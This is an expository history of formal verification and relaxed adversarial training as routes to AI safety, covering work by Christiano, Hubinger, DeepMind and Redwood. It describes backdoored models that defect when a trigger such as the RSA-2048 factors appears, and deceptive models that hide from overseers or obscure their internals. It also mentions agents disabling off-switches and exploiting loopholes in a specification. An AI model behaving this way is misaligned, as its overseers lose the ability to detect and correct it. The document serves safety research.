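Verification would avoid the limits of search, but Christiano saw at least two problems with it: it is extremely hard to prove anything about a model that does interesting computation, and it is unclear what to prove.

He thought complexity might be manageable if the trainers could shape the model to make verification easier, and if the property were easy and the model satisfied it with slack. The two-unit network from the last section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with inputs between −1 and 1, shows why slack helps. Its true maximum is 2, and the linear relaxation's upper bound is 3. The relaxation can't prove that y ≤ 2.5, even though this is true, but it immediately proves that y ≤ 3.5, because that threshold leaves enough slack for the loose bound.

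Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about whether avoiding catastrophe is easy in this sense. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the usual training method, to produce functions that mostly match what the trainers want but depart from it on odd inputs that look ordinary. Adversarial examples are a known case, and he didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove such flaws. Christiano replied that the model didn't have to match a complicated boundary exactly, because many different models would avoid irreversible harm on all inputs, and a model could keep a very wide margin around anything that might cause it. He guessed that classifying every adversarially altered image correctly takes a larger network than classifying most of them correctly.

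If he was right, the poor results of certified training on photographs are weak evidence against his hope, since those networks had to separate similar categories under every small change to the image. The collision-avoidance proofs are a closer match, because a network that must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead still has plenty of freedom. But Katz and colleagues could write that property as a few inequalities on five inputs and five outputs, whereas nobody had a comparable statement of "never do anything catastrophic".

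Specification therefore looked at first like the fatal problem. Christiano offered three ways around it but thought none was satisfactory alone. He expected verification to be a partial solution that people would have to combine with other methods.

### A slow model of the overseer

For this purpose, the satisfaction function g in the verification problem should be the overseer's verdict on the model's output. But the overseer includes a person, and nobody can specify a person formally enough for a proof. Christiano's first suggestion was to train a model of the overseer and use that as g.

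This shifts the problem to the model of the overseer, which the trainers now have to trust. But that model never has to run in deployment, so it can be much slower than f. It might take an hour to judge an answer that f gives in a second. If the trainers can make the slow model reliable, they could use verification to make f reliable too.

The slow model, g, makes verification harder. To bound g(x, f(x)), the verifier has to follow the possible values through f and then through g. If g is ten times the size of f, most of the ReLUs whose signs the bounds leave undecided may be in the specification g. As a model of the overseer, g also has to be right about every output f could give, including strange ones that never came up in its training.

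### An induction without a base case

The second suggestion uses amplification to supply the trusted model. Let A(T) be a team of many copies of a model T, with no person in it. The argument then has the form of a mathematical induction:

- **Base case:** T₀ is a trusted model of the person.
- **Inductive step:** Suppose Tₙ is a trusted model. Then A(Tₙ) is a trusted model of the next overseer, and because it consists only of models, it can serve as a specification. The trainers train a faster model Tₙ₊₁ to imitate it, and a verifier proves that A(Tₙ) would accept the output of Tₙ₊₁ on every input.
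- **Conclusion:** Every model in the sequence can be trusted.

A proof at each round would stop rare flaws from passing to the next overseer, however many rounds there were. But the inductive step works only if a team of trustworthy members is itself trustworthy, and answers that are each acceptable might combine into an unacceptable result. The verifier also has to succeed every time it checks a new model against a specification made of many copies of the previous one.

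The base case has no proof, because T₀ has to stand in for a human and there is no earlier trusted model to check it against. Christiano suggested that the first step might cover only a small range of questions, or use weaker models for which guarantees are more feasible. He also suggested that it might leave out the human and start from some simple, explicit core of reasoning. He found each idea plausible but didn't work any of them out.

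Yudkowsky's doubts about the wider amplification scheme also apply here. He argued that to help build aligned successors more capable than itself, the first model would already have to be very capable, and therefore dangerous. If he is right, a first model weak enough to verify may be too weak to start the sequence. Christiano was betting that a modest first model could lead to a strong one through many small steps.

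### Proof as a contest with a stronger adversary

The third suggestion concerns how attacks relate to proofs. An adversary looks for a single input on which the model fails. The most direct way to prove that no such input exists is to check every input. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, the size of the standard handwritten digits, that would take 2⁷⁸⁴ checks, or about 10²³⁶. Practical proofs can be much shorter because they rule out a larger set of attacks than necessary, including some that no real input could carry out.

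For example, in the two-unit network, the input (1, 0) makes both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ equal 1, so the hidden values are (1, 1) and y = 2. The linear relaxation requires only that each hidden value lie between the ReLU's true output, 1, and the line z/2 + 1, which is 1.5 at z = 1. An adversary bound only by the relaxation can therefore submit the input (1, 0), claim hidden values of (1.5, 1.5) and report y = 3. No allowed input produces those values, because they would require x₁ = 1.5.

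This adversary is *relaxed*, meaning it has more freedom than a real one, so it is harder to defeat. If it fails, the property is proved, and the proof is short. For example, the bound of 3 came from adding two lines, with no case splitting. But the property may still hold if the adversary succeeds, as *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2021) explains for robustness. Here it breaks the claim y ≤ 2.5, which is true of the actual network.

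Raghunathan and colleagues used this same pair of hidden units to show how a semidefinite relaxation restricts the adversary further. The linear relaxation lets it choose each hidden value separately, but the semidefinite one links them. The link is simple enough to derive by hand. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

y = x₁ + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2.

The squares of the two sums are related:

(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4.

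If the squares of two numbers add up to at most 4, their absolute values add up to at most 2√2. So y ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting.

| Attacks the adversary may use | Highest hidden values it can claim at (1, 0) | Highest y over all inputs | Proof that y goes no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ones only | (1, 1) | 2 | Three cases |
| Any that the semidefinite relaxation allows | (1.21, 1.21) | 2.41 | One inequality about squares |
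| Any that the linear relaxation allows | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | Sum of two lines |
| Any within the interval bounds | (2, 2) | 4 | Sum of two limits |

The choice of relaxation matters more on larger networks. For a layer of m units with d inputs and random weights of +1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues showed that the linear bound on the sum of the units is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound grows only like m√d + d√m. They also tested both relaxations on an adversarially trained four-layer digit classifier. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the linear relaxation certified none of 1,000 test images and the semidefinite one certified 82 per cent. An attack succeeded on 9 per cent, so at most another 9 per cent could have been certified. The semidefinite method took about 25 minutes per image, compared with five for the linear one.

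Christiano described other proof systems in the same way. For a proof in formal logic, the adversary has to find any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack. For a *sum-of-squares* proof, of which the semidefinite bound is a simple case, the adversary has to find a *pseudodistribution* over attacks. A pseudodistribution is a set of supposed averages that pass certain consistency checks but need not come from any real collection of inputs.

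He then proposed a way to build the adversary without writing a specification. Suppose an overseer, or a model of one, can already judge whether the system's real behaviour is catastrophic. The developers extend this catastrophe-checker to judge the impossible attacks too, then train an adversary to find attacks that make the model do something the checker flags. If the extended checker still flags every real catastrophe, and no attack succeeds, real or impossible, then the model never fails catastrophically. A later version of adversarial training gives the adversary similar freedom by using pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of situations.

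For the two-unit network, the checker needs no extension, because the threshold of 2.5 applies to any number, whether or not the network can produce it. It is much less obvious how an overseer should judge an answer accompanied by internal values that could never occur. If the checker rejects too many impossible states, the adversary always wins and no model passes, but accepting too many can let real failures through. Even when a trained adversary finds no failures, its search does not prove that none exist. Christiano put "verification" in quotation marks here and expected the result to have a subtle statistical meaning rather than be a traditional certificate. Rohin Shah (2019), summarising the proposal in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, could see some uses for a catastrophe-checker but did not understand the particular method Christiano had in mind.

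### The cost of asking the overseer

Shah also thought that the missing specification probably ruled out verification unless people combined it with other methods, since a central difficulty of AI safety is that nobody can write down a good specification of what they want. Using verification only to pass guarantees from one model to the next seemed possible in theory but very resource-intensive. Most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, but here an overseer must answer every query, which takes substantial resources. This approach would also require extending the specification to all possible inputs from relatively few queries.

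In the comments on his essay, Christiano replied that a faster specification wouldn't help much. The specification in his scheme takes somewhat more computation to run than the model, so as far as he could tell, verification should need only somewhat more computation too. Shah then put the objection in terms of queries, saying that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more queries to the model and the specification than training does, and that this ratio would grow in more complex environments.

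Christiano answered that this depends on the property and the task. The property might be so easy to satisfy that a random model does, or that any given model is close to one that does. If the task also uses nearly all of the model's capacity, verification might add little to the effort of learning it. Shah agreed that his intuition didn't always hold and so wasn't a clear obstruction. He still favoured research on all three techniques because they could remove some failures, but he saw no reason to expect a strong argument for good worst-case performance.

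Neither of them had experimental evidence. A random network plausibly avoids malign failures because it isn't competent at anything. It is harder to establish that a safe model exists close to every *capable* one, and that training can find it. Christiano is also optimistic in his first reply about how much computation verification needs. A specification that takes twice as long to run may take far more than twice as long to verify, because the number of cases can double with every undecided ReLU. His answer therefore depends on having a property with enough slack that easily computed bounds settle almost everything.

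### Verification in DeepMind's plans

DeepMind researchers encountered similar problems through a different alignment agenda. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using a user's feedback on an agent's behaviour to train a *reward model* that scores behaviour as the user would. The agent then learns to earn high scores. For tasks too complex for the user to judge alone, agents trained earlier in the same way help with the evaluation. The paper treats this as an instance of iterated amplification.

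The paper lists formal verification as one of five ways to establish trust in the resulting agent, along with design choices, testing, interpretability and theoretical guarantees. An ambitious goal is a *safety certificate*, something that would convince a third party to trust the system. The term is broader here than in verification because it would include a score on a secret set of tests as well as a machine-checkable proof.

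Researchers had by then verified models with more than a million parameters, and Leike and colleagues took this as a sign that verifying agents of practical size might soon be possible. Parameter counts are weak evidence for this, because Tjeng and colleagues had found that a network's size poorly predicted how long it took to verify. The properties that Leike and colleagues had in mind were also much more ambitious than robustness to small changes in an image. Their examples include how an agent treats its off-switch, which it may have an incentive to disable, and whether it causes side effects unrelated to its task.

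For the specification, the agenda assumes that machine learning can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues compare this to learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, which a network can do from labelled examples without a definition. A learned model could then replace a handwritten specification, much as in Christiano's first suggestion. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a proof would be "only as useful as this learned specification is accurate". They also reproduce results from nine Atari games, where researchers could compare a reward learned from people's preferences with the game's true score. The two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, but poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

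Christiano had counted on training models to be easier to verify as a way to reduce complexity, but this training can make errors in the specification more dangerous. Leike and colleagues warn that it could lead to degenerate solutions that exploit loopholes in a learned specification. Suppose the specification wrongly accepts switching off a fire alarm as a way to keep a building free of alarms. A model trained to satisfy it might learn to switch off the alarm, and the proof that the model complies would be valid. They suggest continually updating the specification with user feedback during training, the same remedy as for agents that exploit a faulty reward. But a proof covers only the version of the specification that the verifier used, so a later correction can mean proving the property again.

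Leike and colleagues also ask for less certainty than Christiano did. They consider complete trust in a system impossible and unnecessary, and aim only for confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones. A proof of one limited property would be useful evidence of that improvement, even if it didn't rule out other catastrophes.

In March 2019, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues) described a DeepMind research programme modelled on software engineering. The paper defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. The programme has three parts: testing a model for violations, training it to satisfy the specification, and proving that it does.

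In the tests, adversaries searched for situations in which reinforcement-learning agents fail. Within minutes, they found failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely. Some agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people on average failed to find the goal in surprisingly simple ones. They still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls. Kohli and colleagues treat these as natural failures, meaning they can occur without anyone provoking them.

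For proofs, they framed verification as finding the largest possible violation of the specification, and used the dual of that problem to compute an upper bound on it. Extra constraints, called *cutting planes*, tightened the interval bounds. The method is sound but incomplete. They had extended it to more kinds of network, including generative models, and to specifications beyond robustness. They acknowledged that verification didn't easily scale to modern networks, which could have hundreds of millions of parameters, and hoped that AI could eventually help with it. They also proposed further research on learning specifications, because correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely. Future systems would have to start from partial specifications and learn the rest from human feedback.

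In a podcast interview the same year, Kohli compared AI safety problems to ones on which programmers had already made substantial progress, though he said that working out what to verify was among the major challenges. Shah liked the comparison but thought the difficulty of specification made AI fundamentally different. Mistakes in a traffic-light system can also be extremely harmful, but engineers can probably state formally what the lights must never do.

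## From 2019: the agenda turns to relaxed adversarial training and transparency

In January 2019, Christiano published *Worst-case guarantees*, a post about how to make a model behave acceptably on every input. He described a case in which adversarial training, the obvious method, would fail however clever the adversary was. He proposed letting the adversary describe a dangerous situation instead of producing one. Hubinger, whom he mentored at OpenAI, developed this into a formal proposal later that year. It depends on an overseer who can inspect the model's internals, and it makes almost no use of formal proof.

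### The factors of RSA-2048

Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody knew these factors in 2019. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but an adversary who wants to trigger the bad behaviour has to find them, and understanding the model perfectly doesn't help. The adversary therefore fails to trigger the behaviour, and the model passes. If someone publishes the factors years later, they could appear in the model's input and make it behave badly.

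Hubinger calls this *conditional defection*. It can arise with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. With RSA-2048, the adversary can at least show that a failing input exists, because people know that the number isn't prime. But a model could instead wait for a text whose hash, a scrambled summary of fixed length, is all zeros. The adversary couldn't show that a failing input exists then, because such a text very probably exists but nobody has proved it.

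Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, give a similar example, in which the model misbehaves whenever the hash of its input starts with 80 zero bits. They suggest that such inputs are too rare to find by brute force but common enough to occur in a large deployment. This isn't quite right, because a deployment would need about 10²⁴ inputs to trigger the failure once, and an adversary who knows the rule could search more efficiently, since hashing a text takes far less computation than running the model on it. RSA-2048 is the better example because someone else could discover the trigger, which could then reach the model.

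A sound verifier would never certify Christiano's model, since a failing input exists. That is an advantage over a search, which would find no failing input in either this model or a safe one. But the verifier might fail to certify a safe model. Suppose the model checks for factors of a number that happens to be prime. The bad behaviour can never occur, but the verifier would in effect have to prove that the number is prime, and loose bounds on a multiplication won't do that.

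*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) generalises the problem with theorems on how well an evaluator can estimate the risk from a model whose behaviour depends on hidden context. One theorem relies on standard unproved assumptions from cryptography, much as Christiano's example relies on factoring being hard. The theorems concern models constructed to be as difficult as possible to evaluate, and don't imply that ordinary training produces such models. The paper leaves open whether some training method or architecture could provably prevent behaviour that depends on hidden context.

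### Descriptions in place of inputs

For the RSA model, an adversary could offer the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano called such a description a *pseudo-input* and set two conditions for using them. It should be easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and if a model does behave unacceptably on some, the adversary should easily find one. The first condition rules out descriptions that already contain the failure, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could be expected to pass.

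In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger replaced this restriction with a probability. Let α be a pseudo-input, and let U mean that the model M behaves unacceptably. The penalty that M receives in training is

P(α) × P(U | α),

the probability that the described situation arises in deployment, multiplied by the probability that M then behaves unacceptably. The adversary looks for an α that makes this product large. The overseer, Amp(M), estimates both probabilities, and the trainers adjust M to reduce the penalty while also training it on its ordinary task.

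Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the factors will turn up during deployment and a 90 per cent chance that M would then misbehave. The penalty is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. A bizarre description might make misbehaviour certain, but if the chance of the described situation occurring is one in a billion, it adds almost nothing to the penalty, so Hubinger no longer needed to ban particular descriptions.

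The product is the probability that α and U both occur, so it can't exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour. It equals that total if α covers every case in which M fails. The simplest such α is "any input at all", which has probability 1. The penalty then becomes the overseer's direct estimate of the risk, and the adversary has nothing left to do. Hubinger still saw reasons to keep an adversary. The trainers can limit it to descriptions that are easy to check, and its success in raising the penalty provides an additional training signal. But he acknowledged that his version moves much of the difficulty from the adversary to the overseer's probability estimates.

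The second factor needs care because how a fixed program behaves under a given condition is partly a question of logic, and probabilities of logical statements aren't well defined in general. Hubinger suggested instead asking the overseer to price a contract that pays $1 if α and U are both true and refunds its price if α is false. The overseer expects to break even at a price of P(U | α), or 90 cents in the example.

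The penalty also gives a different kind of guarantee from a certificate, which covers every input in the set X, however unlikely. Under the penalty, a model can still respond terribly to a situation if the overseer thinks that situation is improbable. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately creates such a situation, unless the overseer has allowed for that.

### What the overseer has to see

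The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can write down, so it has to work out from the model's internals what would happen. Hubinger thought this might be feasible because the overseer needs to know only whether the behaviour would be unacceptable, not what the model would output. A condition also can't affect the model's behaviour if the model has no knowledge of it and no way to test for it. The overseer can therefore ignore most conditions, and it should know about every condition the model knows about because it includes copies of the model.

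This last step assumes that the copies are helpful. If M is already deceptive, its copies may mislead the person they assist. To guard against this, Hubinger suggests using an older copy that people still trust. The overseer would search the training history for the point where unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and the trainers would restart from just before it. This has to happen before the model becomes able to deceive the older copy.

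Assuming that the overseer itself is acceptable, Hubinger listed what else has to be true. Let ε be the largest risk that people will tolerate:

- If the overseer believes the risk is below ε, it really is.
- If the risk is above ε, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
- Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model whose risk the overseer confidently puts below ε.

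Hubinger considered the last condition the most critical. An overseer that starts out uncertain, and stays uncertain about whatever it can't understand, will reject an opaque model even if the adversary offers no clever argument. This helps with the second and third conditions. The fourth requires a capable model transparent enough to remove the overseer's doubts. Incomplete verifiers had a similar difficulty with ordinary networks, and certified training reduced it but made the networks much less accurate. It was unknown whether making a model transparent would reduce its performance as much.

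Hubinger concluded that his proposal should mostly work if a model could be made transparent enough without losing much performance, and that it had little chance otherwise. The overseer would need to know what the model believes about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, what it is trying to achieve, and how it would behave in situations that nobody can construct. He named three ways to achieve this transparency: inspecting a trained model, rewarding transparency during training, and designing the architecture to be easier to understand.

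Proof appears once in Hubinger's proposal, as a way to make the adversary itself safe. He suggested training the adversary solely as a theorem prover that chooses the assumptions of its proofs. But because an adversary's task is to demonstrate failures, its proofs would show that a model misbehaves under certain assumptions, and the absence of such a proof would not show that the model is safe.

### Behaviour, mechanism and the word "verify"

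In a related discussion of corrigibility, Hubinger explained why he wanted to look at mechanisms. He claimed that verifying a behavioural property (what a model does) requires testing every input, while verifying a mechanistic property (how it works) requires only inspecting the model.

The first half of this is false for small networks with formal specifications. For the two-unit network, three short cases proved a behavioural property, that the output never exceeds 2.5, for infinitely many inputs. Katz and colleagues proved behavioural properties of the collision-avoidance networks by propagating bounds and splitting cases. These methods inspect the mechanism, since they examine the weights, but they establish facts about behaviour. Hubinger's claim is right about someone who can only run the model, which was Dijkstra's point about the multiplier. It also fairly described the practical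 options in 2019 for a large model and a property like corrigibility, for which nobody had a formula.

The second half is too optimistic. Inspection readily shows whether two units are connected, but a question that matters for safety is more like "can the unit that recognises post-training dates ever affect the answer?" Even the simpler question of whether a given unit can ever become active, though mechanistic, is a reachability problem of the kind that Katz and colleagues showed to be NP-complete.

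Hubinger also cited Rice's theorem as a reason not to check for deception directly. The theorem says that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property, but it applies to programs that may run forever. A ReLU network takes a fixed number of steps, and given enough time, a complete verifier can decide any property of the network that can be written as linear inequalities. An agent that runs a network repeatedly and has unlimited memory is closer to the programs the theorem covers. Even then, a sound verifier could prove a property for some agents and return "unknown" for the rest.

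In this work, "verify" usually meant inspection by an overseer. For example, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes microscope AI, in which people train a purely predictive model to learn from what it has discovered. They use transparency tools to "verify" that the model isn't searching for ways to achieve a goal. Hubinger notes that it is an open question whether prediction and that kind of search can be sensibly distinguished, so there would be no definite property to prove.

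### Acceptability verification and myopia

Around 2020, Hubinger set out a research agenda called acceptability verification, but he stopped before finishing it. The plan was to start with a model too simple to be deceptive and add an overseer's assessment of its internals to the training loss. As the model grew more capable, the trainers would reject any version unless the overseer could tell it was acceptable. Hubinger didn't expect this to work on a model that was already deceptive, but he hoped that training would never produce one.

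The agenda distinguishes three facts about a model M. S(M) means that it really is safe, in the weak sense of not being catastrophic. A(M) means that it has the property the overseer looks for, and O(M) means that the overseer believes it has that property. Hubinger required two things:

A(M) → S(M), and S(M) ∧ O(M) → A(M).

So the property has to guarantee safety, and the overseer's approval has to be correct whenever the model is safe. These requirements leave five kinds of model:

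| Kind of model | Safe (S) | Has the property (A) | Approved (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good, but the overseer is not convinced | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe, but lacks the property | Yes | No | No |
| Catastrophic and detected | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic and undetected | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows how an overseer's approval differs from a proof. If O were a certificate from a sound verifier, O(M) would imply A(M) for every model, including deceptive ones, because the bounds follow from the weights whatever the model's objective. Hubinger thought it unrealistic to expect this guarantee from an overseer. Approval alone therefore doesn't establish that a model is safe, and people also have to know how training produced it.

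For this reason, the agenda requires a buffer of models that are still safe but fail the overseer's check. No single training step may cross the buffer, and training inside it must always lead away from the catastrophic models. Detecting deception and then training it away would be too risky, because the easiest change might be for the model to hide its deception better. A buffer could also vanish as training continues. While a model is bad at lying, the overseer catches each attempt, but a more capable model might become deceptive and good at hiding it almost at once. A wider buffer protects better but excludes more safe models, perhaps including the most useful ones.

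The leading candidate for A was *myopia*. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer the overseer would give, and ignores the output's consequences. Deception requires a model to behave well now for the sake of a later gain, which a myopic model doesn't seek. As an example of non-myopic behavior, Hubinger suggests that a model trained to predict a person who consults it might give simpler and less useful answers because they make the person easier to predict.

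Myopia seems more definite than acceptability, since it concerns how a model chooses and doesn't require a list of everything that would be bad. But it isn't enough for safety. A system that cares only about the next second could do great damage in that second, and a myopic model might create another that isn't myopic. Hubinger also described myopia in terms of goals and world models, which an overseer might learn to recognise. A verifier would need myopia expressed as a condition on weights and activations.

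*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* shows how central relaxed adversarial training and transparency had become to Hubinger's thinking by May 2020. Five of the eleven proposals have relaxed adversarial training in their titles, and three others have transparency tools. The remaining three (microscope AI, amplification with intermittent oversight, and a system that works only on science and mathematics) also rely on transparency tools. No title mentions formal verification. Hubinger warned that the list was incomplete and that his versions might differ from those the proposals' creators would endorse.

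With intermittent oversight, the overseer may have to catch deception after the fact. Relaxed adversarial training uses the overseer's assessment in every round, which might steer the model away from deception before it starts. But the model may learn to satisfy the overseer without having the property it checks for, for example by making its internals harder to read. Certified training avoids this particular problem because the verifier's bound remains true, although a network trained to lower that bound may become useless. This advantage disappears if the specification is learned and has loopholes.

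### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested ordinary adversarial training in a project that Christiano had suggested. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a system that would continue stories without ever injuring a character. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model generated the next sentence from three sentences of fan fiction, and a 304-million-parameter classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence described or implied an injury. The system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. Ziegler confirmed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), that the team had not retrained the story-writing model, so safety depended entirely on the classifier.

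The team had deliberately chosen a kind of failure that can't be formally specified. They say this is why they couldn't use certificates or verification, and they relied on human contractors to judge the sentences.

They trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand. GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased these into 12,514 more. Finally, contractors wrote 4,904 examples with an editing tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. In an informal test, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the suggestions, but only one in three and a half hours without them.

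The filter worked well on ordinary stories even before any attacks. About 2.4 per cent of unfiltered sentences contained an injury. The first classifier reduced the estimated rate to 0.003 per cent, mainly because the team set a strict threshold, accepting only sentences to which the classifier gave less than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being injurious. That threshold rejected roughly 30 per cent of random examples, but quality hardly suffered. People comparing filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones about 49 per cent of the time.

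Adversarial training had no measurable effect on this rate. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 were injurious, and the first and last classifiers each missed two. The final estimate was 0.002 per cent, well within the uncertainty of the first estimate. However, contractors using the tool needed about twice as long to find a failure in the last classifier as in the first. Much smaller failure rates would have been very expensive to measure by sampling. The formula in Hubinger's post gives about an even chance of at least one injury in the next 100,000 sentences, even after 100,000 without one.

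Four months after the paper, Ziegler, writing as dmz, published a much less positive assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen "well short". A colleague using the editing tool took about 40 minutes to write an example in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious, which was low enough to pass.

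Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, without becoming more robust elsewhere. It had barely learned even the tool-assisted examples, and at an ordinary cut-off of 50 per cent it judged more than 99 per cent of those held back for validation to be harmless. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Ziegler thought these choices could explain the poor results, so he didn't regard the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work.

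The experiment also tested a different kind of failure from the one Christiano feared most. A small classifier could fail by not recognising that a sentence implies a death, whereas the RSA model misbehaves despite understanding the situation perfectly. Ziegler wanted later experiments to use catastrophes that take competence to cause, so that a model could avoid them simply by not causing them.

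### Attacks on a model's internal values

Ziegler and colleagues thought addressing some failures might require relaxed adversarial training, and they named the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues as an existing example. *Latent adversarial training*, which researchers later applied to language models, gives the adversary similar freedom over internal values but doesn't produce a proof. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) thanks Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for posts on the idea.

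Let f(x) be the internal values of a network at some layer when it reads x, and let h be the rest of the network. The adversary adds a change δ of limited size to these values, and the trainers adjust the weights to minimise the average over the training examples of

max loss(h(f(x) + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the desired output. In the RSA example, one internal value might record whether the factors are present. The adversary could then change this value without factoring anything. But the model might spread the check across many values or disguise it so that no small change has the same effect. Some changes will also put the network in states that no input could cause, and training against those may sacrifice useful abilities.

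The adversary usually searches for δ by projected gradient descent, as in attacks on images, so it may miss the δ that maximizes the loss. A verifier would compute an upper bound on the loss over every permitted δ. To turn that bound into a guarantee about real inputs, someone would also have to show that the permitted values of δ cover every internal state those inputs can produce.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) combined the technique with existing training methods to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), remove dangerous knowledge, and remove backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). Backdoors are the closest of these to Christiano's example. The jailbreak experiments tested a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters against six kinds of attack, ranging from plain requests to automatically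 optimised text. They also measured general ability and compliance with harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly robust.

By 2026, researchers were mostly making latent adversarial training more efficient or using it as a component of other systems. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), earlier work had used at least 150,000 harmless examples and up to 4,500 harmful ones. Its own variant trains on 66 statements about personality traits and mentions no harms, in the hope that good behaviour will generalise to harms the model hasn't seen. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes the method more efficient for text classifiers by training small adjustments to their internal values. It measures robustness by counting how many correctly classified examples an attack can make the classifier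 get wrong.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses the technique to stop language models from leaking information. The adversary takes eight steps to alter the internal values at four depths in the network, and training updates only an added component with about 2 per cent of the model's parameters. The paper calls the result of this search the "worst-case perturbation", but eight steps can't rule out a worse one. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), which concerns adversarial training more generally, is more careful and limits its claims to an "evaluation worst case", defined as the worst case that a fixed procedure finds. The procedure uses several attack strategies, random sampling and a larger search budget than training had, but the paper acknowledges that this search could still miss the true worst case.

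### Verification in current agendas

In 2025, Anthropic published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of problems that its alignment researchers considered important. Its main headings include evaluating capabilities and alignment, understanding what models are thinking, AI control, overseeing systems smarter than people, and adversarial robustness. It has no heading for formal verification and doesn't propose it under the others. It does use the word "verify" in a passage on monitors that read a model's internal values. Researchers train these monitors on artificial examples of bad behaviour and would then need to verify by experiment that they also work on real ones.

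The absence of verification from Anthropic's list is only modest evidence about the field, since Anthropic describes the list as a "tasting menu" and not a complete survey. But the list does include some of the problems Christiano had considered using proof for, such as finding out how a model would behave in circumstances nobody can anticipate. Anthropic recommends addressing these with better evaluations, the study of model internals and safeguards that would hold even if the model were misaligned.

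Christiano continued to work on the worst case, but he used the term for the worst way that machine learning might turn out to work, such as in what networks learn and how they generalise. In *My research methodology*, he looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they lead to a model that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. Passing this test would be a strong argument for a method, but it wouldn't prove how a particular network responds to every input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, studies how to estimate a model's average behaviour from its internal structure instead of relying only on samples.

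### Stated and inferred reasons

None of these researchers announced that verification had failed. In 2018, Christiano doubted it would work because interesting models are too complex to prove things about and nobody knows what to prove. Hubinger said he preferred mechanisms because the alternative supposedly required testing every input, and he cited Rice's theorem against checking for deception directly. Neither of Hubinger's arguments rules out verifying a fixed network. Ziegler and colleagues gave the clearest reason, that they couldn't formally specify the failure, but they had deliberately chosen a task with that property.

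Other likely reasons have to be inferred from what the researchers worked on. One is that their main concern had become deception. A deceptive answer can be identical to an honest one and differ only in why the model gives it, so a ban on deception is much harder to express as a set of allowed outputs than "never advise clear of conflict".

Relaxed adversarial training may also have made proof seem less necessary. Christiano's workarounds for the missing specification already relied on an overseer's judgement. If people have to trust the overseer anyway, it is simpler to ask it whether a model is safe than to prove that the model satisfies a copy of its judgement. A proof would also cover rare inputs that the overseer never thought about, but it would require a verifier that could handle both the model and the copy. By 2020 the largest language models had more than 100 billion parameters,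 far more than any network in the first verification results.

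## 2020 to 2026: how large a network can be verified

Verifiers also improved after 2020. In the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, four tools proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the same tools left many properties undecided for image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters that were built as transformers, the design language models also use. What a verifier can handle still depends less on the number of parameters than on how many inputs may vary, how far they may vary, and which operations the network performs on them.

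### Faster bounds and fewer cases

Many of the first verifiers relied on general-purpose solvers on ordinary processors. Linear bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do fast, and a GPU can bound many cases at once. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in both 2025 and 2026 followed this design.

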